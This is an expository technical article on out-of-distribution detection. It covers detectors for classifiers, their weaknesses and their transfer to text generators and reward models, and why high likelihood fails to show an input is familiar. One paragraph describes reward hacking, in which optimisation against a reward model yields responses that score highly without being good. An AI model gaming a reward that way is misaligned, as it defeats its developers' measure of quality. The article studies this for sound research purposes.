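# Does out-of-distribution detection carry over from classifiers to reward models and generated text?

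## Background: the detection task, the standard detectors and three kinds of model output

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Researchers developed most of its methods for image classifiers. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object must give one of those ten answers for any photograph, even if it shows something else. Developers now apply the same methods to language models, which generate text, and to reward models, which output one number for how good a response to a prompt is. If the methods can detect when a reward model or text generator is handling unfamiliar inputs, an operator could send the case to a person, or stop a training run before it optimises a score that no longer reflects the quality of the response.

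A detector may flag an input for any of three reasons. The input may be unusual, meaning far from the reference data. The model may be uncertain, with its output spread over several answers. Or the output may be wrong. These conditions often occur together, but not always. For example, a classifier may confidently mislabel a strange picture, or correctly label a blurred picture of a familiar object while still being uncertain. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as two problems and ran separate experiments on each.

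### A score and a threshold

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from a stated reference distribution, usually that of the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The label depends on the reference, so a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals but ID for a classifier of vehicles. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, so they wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about forty detectors. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in some region where the reference distribution has practically none. This is strict because it excludes shifts in which familiar kinds of input only become more or less common. The definition does not depend on classes. In one of their examples, a model predicts how positive a film review is, and a sentence about something other than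 films is OOD.

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and flags x as OOD when S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. (Many papers flip the sign, so that a high score means ID.) Nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will turn up, so practitioners usually set λ on reference data alone. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the common choice, a threshold that lets about 95% of ID inputs pass. The detector then falsely flags about 5% of the reference data, but there is no guarantee about how many OOD inputs it will miss.

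A semantic shift introduces content that the reference data lacks, such as a new class or topic. A covariate shift changes the form of inputs but not the right answer. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and illustrates them with driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a vision system that never learned the category. Night-time is a covariate shift because the categories stay the same, though the system may perform worse in the dark. Most image benchmarks reward a detector only for flagging semantic shift, on the reasoning that a classifier should still label a blurred dog as a dog.

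Near-OOD inputs differ slightly from the reference data and far-OOD inputs differ greatly, but there is no agreed way to measure the difference. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, includes CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, it uses photographs of other objects as near-OOD and images such as handwritten digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. The near sets contain only semantic shift, while the far sets also contain obvious covariate shift. This rule doesn't work for ImageNet, because its thousand classes are so varied that almost any object resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how hard they were for detectors, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that split. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because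 the harder sets were labelled near-OOD.

### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector scores twenty ID inputs and twenty OOD inputs, with these invented results:

| Score (high = OOD-like) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ID inputs | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of OOD inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a randomly chosen ID input. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The 20 OOD and 20 ID inputs form 400 pairs. Each of the eighteen OOD inputs at 5 scores higher than nineteen ID inputs, which gives 342 pairs. The OOD input at 2 scores higher than the ten ID inputs at 1, which adds 10 pairs, and the OOD input at 0 scores higher than none. The AUROC is therefore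 352/400, or 0.88.

FPR95 does involve a threshold. It is the false-positive rate when the detector catches 95% of the positive class, and it depends on which class is positive. If OOD is positive, the detector has to catch 19 of the 20 OOD inputs, so the threshold must drop to 2. Ten of the 20 ID inputs score 2 or more, so FPR95 is 50%. If ID is positive, the detector has to accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, so it must accept every score up to 3. This also admits two OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 10%. AUROC is 0.88 either way because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every comparison unchanged.

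Papers are inconsistent about whether ID or OOD data is the positive class. Yang and colleagues treated ID as positive in the first OpenOOD benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues treated OOD as positive in its successor a year later. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, declares OOD positive but reports the false-positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Under the declared convention that rate would always be 5%, so the figures presumably follow the opposite one. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies cite one another while switching between the two computations without explanation. FPR95 figures are comparable only if they use the same positive class.

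AUROC has its own weakness, because a detector can score well on it and still miss many out-of-distribution inputs at the fixed threshold a deployed system needs. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence. ODIN had an AUROC of 0.99 against Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, and 0.90 against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At a single threshold that let 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass, it missed 4% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 51% of the SVHN images.

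### Four detectors for a classifier with K classes

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into features h(x), the vector of internal activations just before its last layer. The last layer turns the features into K logits, one number fⱼ(x) for each class j. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives K probabilities that add up to 1.

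The oldest of the standard detectors is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

MSP(x) = maxⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

An input with a low value counts as OOD. The method assumes that there are several competing logits and that none clearly exceeds the others when the input is unfamiliar. The value is badly misleading as a literal probability. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The value was much better for ranking inputs. On CIFAR-10, it separated test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 0.93. Detecting OOD inputs and detecting classification errors are different tasks, but they are easy to confuse because the same value did fairly well at both.

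The energy score keeps information that the softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it, at its simplest setting, as

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

and read a high value as OOD. The two scores are close relatives, since log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxⱼ fⱼ(x). The softmax confidence is the energy after one has shifted all the logits so that the largest is zero. Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss with two images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number. Their softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, practically the same. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six OOD datasets the switch from softmax to energy cut the average FPR95 (ID positive) from 51% to 33%, although AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 and fell slightly on the house numbers.

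Energy assumes that the overall size of the logits tracks how familiar an input is. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of training data because it raises the logit of the right class, which dominates the sum. But the training loss does not fix the energy level, since adding the same constant to all K logits of an input changes its energy without changing its softmax or its loss. Low energy on familiar inputs is therefore a by-product of how training usually goes. Logits can also be biased towards some classes whatever the input, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts the average ID logits before computing the energy.

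The other two detectors ignore the logits and measure distance between features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = minⱼ (h(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μⱼ)

Here μⱼ is the mean feature vector of the training examples in class j, and S is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how much the features vary around their class means in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of S makes a gap of a given size count more in directions where training features vary little and less where they vary a lot. The formula gives the squared distance. The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cluster around its mean. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that a model of Gaussian clusters with one shared covariance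 yields class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier. This suggests, but does not prove, that the features of a softmax classifier follow such a pattern. With CIFAR-10 as the reference and house numbers as OOD, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.90 for softmax confidence.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption directly and found that the features of each class failed a standard test of normality. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. It scales every feature vector to length 1, z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

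R(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is that example's scaled vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. On one and the same classifier, average FPR95 (ID positive) over five OOD datasets was 29% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis average hides wild swings, from 6% on one dataset to 84% on another. The nearest-neighbour method needs the training features at hand, tens of thousands of vectors for CIFAR-10 and over a million for ImageNet, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only their means and covariance. It is also the only one of the four formulas in which no class index appears, although a network trained on class labels still produced the features.

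Zhang and colleagues ran all four under one protocol. Their AUROCs, rounded, were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

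No detector is best on every benchmark, and the ranking on ten classes does not predict the ranking on a thousand. The Mahalanobis distance falls the most, almost to chance on near-OOD images. On a different selection of datasets, again with ImageNet as the reference, Wang and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of only 0.37 on photographs of scenes, which means it tended to rank them as more familiar than ImageNet's own test images. All four scores are also sensitive to changes in the form of the images. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled ImageNet pictures to the ID side, the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

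So the methods carry over imperfectly even from one image classifier to another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is flawed. Zhang and colleagues left open whether detectors designed for image classifiers would generalise to other problems and kinds of data.

### Class logits, next-token probabilities and a single reward

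The classifier is the simplest case. It has a fixed list of K categories and outputs one logit per category for each input. The labels sort the training data into K groups.

A text generator also produces logits and a softmax, but it does so again at every step. Its categories are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary, and each step yields a probability for every possible next token given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y with T tokens is the product

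p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. If each token has probability 0.5, a response of twenty tokens has a probability of about one in a million, and one of forty tokens about one in a trillion. Researchers therefore often report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is 2 in both cases. Whether a low likelihood shows that a text is OOD is a separate question. Classes also have a different meaning in text generation. An image classifier uses the class "cat" to describe the whole input, whereas "cat" as a next token is only one way to continue a sentence, and there are often many acceptable ways.

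A reward model takes a prompt and a response together and returns one number, r(x, y). Hardly anyone can say that a summary deserves 3.7, but people can say which of two summaries they prefer, so developers train on pairs. For a prompt x, let y⁺ be the response that a human or AI judge preferred and y⁻ the one the judge rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that

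P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

and training minimises the average over all pairs of the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the preferred response has reward 2 and the rejected one has reward 1, the model gives the observed preference a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability and loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so any amount added to both that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

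The formula is equivalent to a softmax over two logits. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) uses this to measure a reward model's confidence, treating the two responses as the classes. But a reward model resembles a classifier only loosely. A classifier has the same categories for every input, while a reward model's two "classes" are whichever responses were paired. A response that arrives alone has a single logit and no other to compare it with.

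Reward models exist because human judges are too slow and costly to rate every response a language model produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start from an SFT model, a language model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. They sample responses from it or from similar models, collect comparisons between the responses and train the reward model on those comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-reward responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Best-of-N, which takes less compute, samples N responses, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. LeVine and colleagues also mention using a reward model at inference time to estimate how well finished responses meet the standard it learned.

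Both kinds of optimisation move responses away from the reward model's training data, because they select for high reward, whereas the training comparisons came from ordinary samples. Suppose the SFT model produces a peculiar kind of response once in a thousand tries. The comparison data will contain few examples of it, so the reward model may well score it wrongly. If the score is too low, little happens, since the optimiser avoids such responses. If it is too high, and the reward model ranks this kind above all others, best-of-100 will return it whenever it appears among the hundred samples, which happens about 9.5% of the time. Best-of-N can return only responses that the SFT model already produces occasionally. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection over thousands of updates, so responses that the SFT model would practically never have written can become common. When the resulting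 responses score highly without being good, this is called reward hacking. Distribution shift for an image classifier usually comes from outside, such as from a new camera or an unforeseen object, whereas for a reward model, the training run that relies on its scores also produces the shift.

The two newer outputs strain the four detectors in different places:

| Detector | What it assumes | Text generator (next-token probabilities) | Reward model (one scalar) |
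|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Several logits compete, and a familiar input has a clear winner | Familiar text often allows many next tokens, so there may be no clear winner | A single logit has no rival, so its softmax is always 1 |
| Energy | The overall size of the logits tracks familiarity | Each token has its own energy, and no rule fixes how to combine them | The energy of one response is minus its reward, and the pairwise loss leaves the level open |
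| Mahalanobis distance | Features form one cluster per class | No class labels define the clusters | Labels say which response won, and do not sort responses into classes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | The training features are at hand | The training text is often unavailable, or too large to store as features | Developers do not always release the comparison data |

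## What "in-distribution" means for open-ended text

An animal classifier has a list of classes, and a photograph of a car is OOD because its subject isn't on that list. A text generator has no such list, and people can type anything into it, so calling a text OOD requires some other definition. There are at least six candidates, and they conflict even on ordinary cases.

Suppose a developer takes a language model pretrained on a broad sample of the web and fine-tunes it to summarise BBC news articles. The model then receives four texts: an article from CNN, a recipe, a French translation of the CNN article, and a fluent article in the BBC's style with one false claim, such as that a minister who is still in office has resigned. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the first two as examples of prompts that a news summariser should flag. It cites an earlier finding that a summariser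 trained on BBC articles commonly answered CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

These are the most plausible labels under each definition:

| A text is OOD if ... | CNN article | Recipe | CNN article in French | BBC-style article with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its probability under the BBC distribution is below a threshold | Depends on the threshold | OOD | OOD | ID |
| it lies outside the typical set of BBC articles | Borderline | OOD | OOD | ID |
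| it has a different source from the fine-tuning corpus | OOD | OOD | OOD | ID only if the BBC published it |
| its content is new, and not merely its form | Mostly ID | OOD | Mostly ID | ID |
| it is unlike the pretraining data | ID | ID | ID, if the web sample included French | ID |
| the model handles it badly | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the task |

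### Improbable text and atypical text

Hofmann and colleagues define the OOD texts as the set

{x : p_ID(x) < ε}

where p_ID is the distribution that produced the training inputs and ε is a density threshold. The definition is exact and needs no classes. But nobody knows p_ID, so in practice a language model has to estimate it. A fixed ε would also flag long articles before strange ones, since probability shrinks with length. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found the probability of a whole text so sensitive to its length that they used perplexity instead. Perplexity still leaves the threshold open, and a small change in it can move the CNN article from one side to the other. The false claim hardly matters under this definition, because a false resignation is about as probable a piece of news as a real one.

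Strange text can have lower perplexity than normal text. Arora and colleagues used MNLI as their in-distribution set, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second. Their OOD set contained the same kind of pairs, but with "and true is true" added five times to the end of the first sentence. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.20, which means the altered text had lower perplexity than the normal text in about four comparisons out of five.

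A definition based on the typical set avoids this. A text is then OOD if it falls outside the region that contains nearly all samples from the reference, whether it is too surprising or too predictable. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that a region without samples can still have high density. If the recipe is so formulaic that it is more predictable to the model than almost any news story, it is ID under the density definition but OOD under the typical-set definition.

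### Where the text came from

Experimenters usually define in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) text by source, choosing one dataset as ID and another as OOD. When they describe OOD text as "not in the fine-tuning corpus", they mean text from outside the distribution behind the corpus. Otherwise, every new BBC article would be OOD for a model fine-tuned on BBC articles.

A text's words may not reveal its source. The article about the false resignation is ID if the BBC published it by mistake and OOD if a forger wrote the same words, so no detector that reads only the text could tell the two cases apart. Ahmed and Courville (2020) gave another reason to question treating a different dataset as OOD. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, they argued that the differences that matter in practice are differences in meaning, for a specified context.

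A dataset's name can also mislead people about what it contains. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of scanned documents in sixteen categories. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, and later studies used receipts and business cards as OOD documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, found receipts in the "budget" category and business cards under "resume". A detector that correctly recognised a receipt as in-distribution would have been marked wrong. If this can happen with sixteen labelled categories, it can easily happen with an unlabelled news archive, since the BBC, for example, also publishes recipes.

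### Form and content

Arora and colleagues divide OOD texts by what has changed. They represent a text x by semantic features φₛ(x), which depend on the label y that the model must predict, and background features φ_b(x), which don't:

p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b) and p(φₛ | y) ≠ p(φₛ)

A background shift is a change mainly in the background features, close to what image researchers call covariate shift. A semantic shift is a change mainly in the semantic features. For a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, moving from films to books is a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but "best" is still praise. For a flight-booking assistant, a customer's request for a meal voucher is a semantic shift.

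The definitions also predict which detectors will work. Arora and colleagues assume that the two sets of features are independent, and Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b) p(φₛ | y) p(y) ∝ p(φₛ | y) p(y)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels. Softmax confidence should therefore be unaffected by a pure background shift, while perplexity depends on every word. Arora and colleagues tested this on fourteen pairs of datasets, using a classifier and a language model of similar size. With short film reviews as the reference and Yelp reviews of businesses as OOD, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.99 and softmax confidence 0.58. With five categories of news as the reference and 36 others as OOD, perplexity had 0.60 and softmax confidence 0.79. Perplexity was better on eleven of the twelve background pairs, and softmax confidence was better on both semantic pairs, though two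 pairs are little evidence.

A summariser has no label y. The nearest equivalent is the summary, and almost anything in an article may affect its summary, so very little counts as background. Whether the article's language counts depends on the developer's intention, which can't be read off the text. If the developer wants English summaries of articles in any language, the language is background, and the French translation should get the same summary as the original. If the summary should be in the language of the article, the translation changes nearly every word of the right output.

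### Why fine-tuning helps with one shift and hurts with the other

The choice between form and content also affects which features a detector should use. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, applied distance-based detectors to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, before and after fine-tuning it as a classifier on the ID data. Their "non-semantic shift" is Arora and colleagues' background shift. The AUROCs, averaged over four pairs of datasets for each kind of shift, were:

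| Detector | Features | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Pretrained | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Pretrained | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning gathers the texts of each class into a tight cluster and leaves unseen classes outside the clusters, which helps detect semantic shift. Chen and colleagues suspected that it also erases general information the classifier doesn't need, such as a text's length. In one of their dataset pairs, the ID reviews average 19 tokens and the OOD reviews 230, so length alone nearly separates the two. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly tested how well the features still revealed a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both kinds of information faded as training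 went on, and the detector's AUROC fell too, while classification accuracy rose.

That is a correlation, so the paper also tests training methods meant to preserve the pretrained features. The most effective one cut the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 (ID positive) on non-semantic shift from 81% to 60%. This supports the explanation, but FPR95 was still twice the 30% obtained with the original pretrained features, and the same method raised FPR95 on semantic shift from 34% to 42%.

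Their detector, GNOME, combines the two sets of features. It computes a text's Mahalanobis distance in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned network, standardises each distance by its mean and standard deviation on ID validation texts, and averages the two. Over all eight pairs, its FPR95 was about 8 points lower than the best earlier method's.

GNOME makes it easier to flag both kinds of shift, but a developer may not want to flag both. Chen and colleagues favour caution, because accuracy tends to drop under non-semantic shift and some mistakes have serious consequences. Arora and colleagues suggest that where a model performs well on a new domain, adapting it may be better than rejecting the input. Their accuracy figures support both views. The accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews rose from 93.8% to 94.4% when it was tested on Yelp reviews. The accuracy of a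 model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentence pairs came from a different collection.

### The pretraining data

The definitions so far use BBC articles, or another task dataset, as the reference. But the summariser learned most of its English, and any French, during pretraining. If the pretraining data is the reference, all four texts are probably ID, since a broad sample of the web contains CNN articles, recipes, French news and many false claims.

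It is hard to be certain whether a text was in a language model's pretraining data. Many developers don't disclose that data, and according to *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the scale, composition and origins of these corpora are difficult to audit. The model's predictions don't settle the question either, because texts from inside and outside the corpus can have overlapping patterns of loss from token to token. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) worked with OLMo2, a language model with public training data, and still could not establish whether that data included their supposedly OOD test sets. Searching so large a corpus was harder than they had expected, and two statistical tests were mostly inconclusive. For models trained on images and text from the web, *OODBench* (2026) describes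 OOD labels based on new categories as ill-posed in theory and impossible to verify in practice.

Even a complete index of the pretraining data would not fully determine what is in-distribution, because the task matters as well as the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that broad pretraining increases coverage, but that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. The same model can fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. For example, a CNN article may be in-distribution for the BBC summariser while the instruction "summarise this for a ten-year-old" is not.

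### What the model can do well

Many people who ask whether an input is OOD want to know whether the model will perform well on it. We could therefore define x as OOD for a model f if the expected loss of f on x exceeds some tolerance, which makes the label depend on the model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that under the usual definition, the label depends only on the task and the training data. Two models trained on the same articles then share the same OOD inputs, even if one summarises CNN articles well and the other outputs a copyright notice.

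The two definitions can give opposite judgments of the same detector. One example involves the classifier that did slightly better on Yelp reviews than on film reviews. Simple word counts separated the two sets of reviews almost perfectly, so they clearly differ. A detector that doesn't flag the Yelp reviews therefore fails by the source definition but is correct by the performance definition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) found that several detectors did worse than chance on this pair. The paper's suspected explanation is that Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion, which makes the classifier more confident.

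The correct answer to a familiar question can also change. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of asking a model trained before 2023 which team Lionel Messi plays for. It may answer Paris Saint-Germain, although he has moved to Inter Miami. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, would count this as a semantic shift, which they define as a change in P(y | x), whether or not P(x) also changes. But the question is still an ordinary one, so a detector that looks for unusual inputs won't flag it.

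The article with the false claim raises a similar problem. A faithful summary repeats the claim, so the model has done well and the article is ID if the task is to summarise what the article says, but the model has failed and the article is OOD if the task is to inform readers correctly. Defining OOD by performance therefore merges whether an input is unusual with whether the output is wrong, and a developer who needs to know whether the output is wrong would do better to check that directly.

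### Making a case where the answer is known

To test a detector, researchers need texts that are clearly in-distribution or clearly OOD. Natural text rarely provides them for a model pretrained on the web, so some researchers train a small model on restricted data and then add something the data lacks.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, did this with TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should therefore contain no typos. They trained a language model with 25 million parameters only on these stories, using 650 million tokens. They then chose a percentage of words and put one typo in each, by swapping two adjacent letters, replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or changing the capitalisation. Each token was a single character, so a typo could not change how a word was split into tokens. They could therefore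 set the exact amount of shift from the TinyStories corpus.

They measured the effect with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the language model's internal activations from a small number of active units, each of which ideally stands for one concept. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more units became active than on clean text. Suresh and colleagues combined this with the reconstruction error in one score:

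F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here h is the activation vector for a token, ĥ is its reconstruction, s is the median reconstruction error on training text, zᵢ is the strength of unit i, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which that unit is active. A text scores highly if the autoencoder reconstructs its activations badly or needs rarely used units. F is called an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy computed from logits.

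| AUROC for clean stories against stories with typos | 20% of words | 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder score | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.78 |

So the shift is detectable, and larger shifts are easier to detect, but the detectors gave high scores to different texts. With typos in 20% of words, the autoencoder score's correlation with each of the other two scores was below 0.09 in absolute value. Even when everyone accepts the labels, different detectors can give nearly unrelated measures of how OOD a text is.

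Suresh and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with a far larger and more varied training corpus. The scores of clean and misspelt stories overlapped more, probably because Llama's training data already contained many typos. But typos in only 5% of the words in a set of exam questions still reduced its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. For Llama, typos are probably ID by the pretraining definition and OOD by the performance definition. Developers can use the small model as a clean test of a detector's sensitivity to spelling, but not to decide what to count as OOD for a model like Llama.

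### Prompts and outputs

Either the input or the output of a text generator may be unusual. Hofmann and colleagues measure the two separately, using the summariser's internal representations of the article and of the summary it generates, and the same detector can do much better on one than on the other. When a CNN article yields a copyright notice, the input is unfamiliar and the output is short, fluent and useless. An ordinary BBC article can also lead to an odd output, for instance if the model keeps repeating a phrase.

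Outputs need their own reference distribution. It could be the summaries that BBC journalists wrote or the summaries that the fine-tuned model usually produces, but a persistent flaw in the model's summaries would look normal if they were the reference. In a conversation, the distinction between inputs and outputs blurs because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the related point that, in interactive use, the data distribution depends on the model's own behaviour. It also counts the format, the scoring rule and the judge as parts of the distribution that a benchmark defines, so a change in how answers are marked can be a distribution shift even if nothing else changes.

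### A label relative to a reference and a purpose

Each of the four texts is ID under some definitions and OOD under others. Knowing more about the texts would not settle which label is right, because a text is OOD only with respect to a particular reference and purpose. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, likewise leaves the meaning of "distribution" to the application. For example, a program that plays one video game should perhaps refuse to act in any changed environment, whereas an image classifier should still work when the style of the images changes.

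Leaving out the reference can hide how narrow a result is. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four meanings of the term and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. Boglioni and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model that scored 86.0% on one OOD test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After they controlled for performance on ID data, better results on one OOD set went with better results on another for some models and worse results for others.

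"In-distribution" is a useful term even though it depends on a chosen reference. The developer of the BBC summariser can name both the reference and the purpose, and can score an article before the model summarises it and without knowing the right summary, whereas finding out whether a summary is wrong requires someone to read the article. Yang and colleagues argue more broadly, in their survey of foundation models, that even very large models are limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong about rare or hostile inputs, so it is worth flagging such inputs for a person to review. The argument is strongest for a system with a narrow job. The developer of a general assistant wants it to handle CNN articles, recipes and French text, and would need a different reference, such as the kinds of request on which the assistant has passed its tests.

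## Why a high likelihood does not show that an input is in-distribution

Under the density definition, an input is OOD if its probability is low. An obvious way to detect such inputs is to train a generative model on the reference data and flag any new input to which the model gives a low likelihood p(x). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail completely, even on inputs that no person would confuse with the training data. Many researchers had expected generative models to avoid the overconfidence of classifiers.

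### House numbers and photographs of animals

The experiments mainly used Glow, a model that turns an image into a vector of Gaussian noise through a series of invertible steps and can therefore compute the image's exact likelihood. One copy was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. The results below are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

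| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of about 1.1 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. Under a model of animals and vehicles, a typical picture of a house number is therefore roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical picture of an animal or vehicle.

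The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods lay higher, so a few odd images did not cause the result. The same thing happened with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging five copies of Glow made no difference, and stopping the training early would not have either. But a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

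Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution. The derivation covers only a restricted version of Glow and relies on a rough approximation, but Nalisnick and colleagues tested and confirmed its prediction that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raises its likelihood.

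### The same failure with a perfect model

Glow is not a perfect model of CIFAR-10, so one might blame its errors. But a perfect model can fail in the same way. Let p be the reference distribution and q the distribution of some other inputs. The average log-likelihood that p gives to inputs from q is

E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

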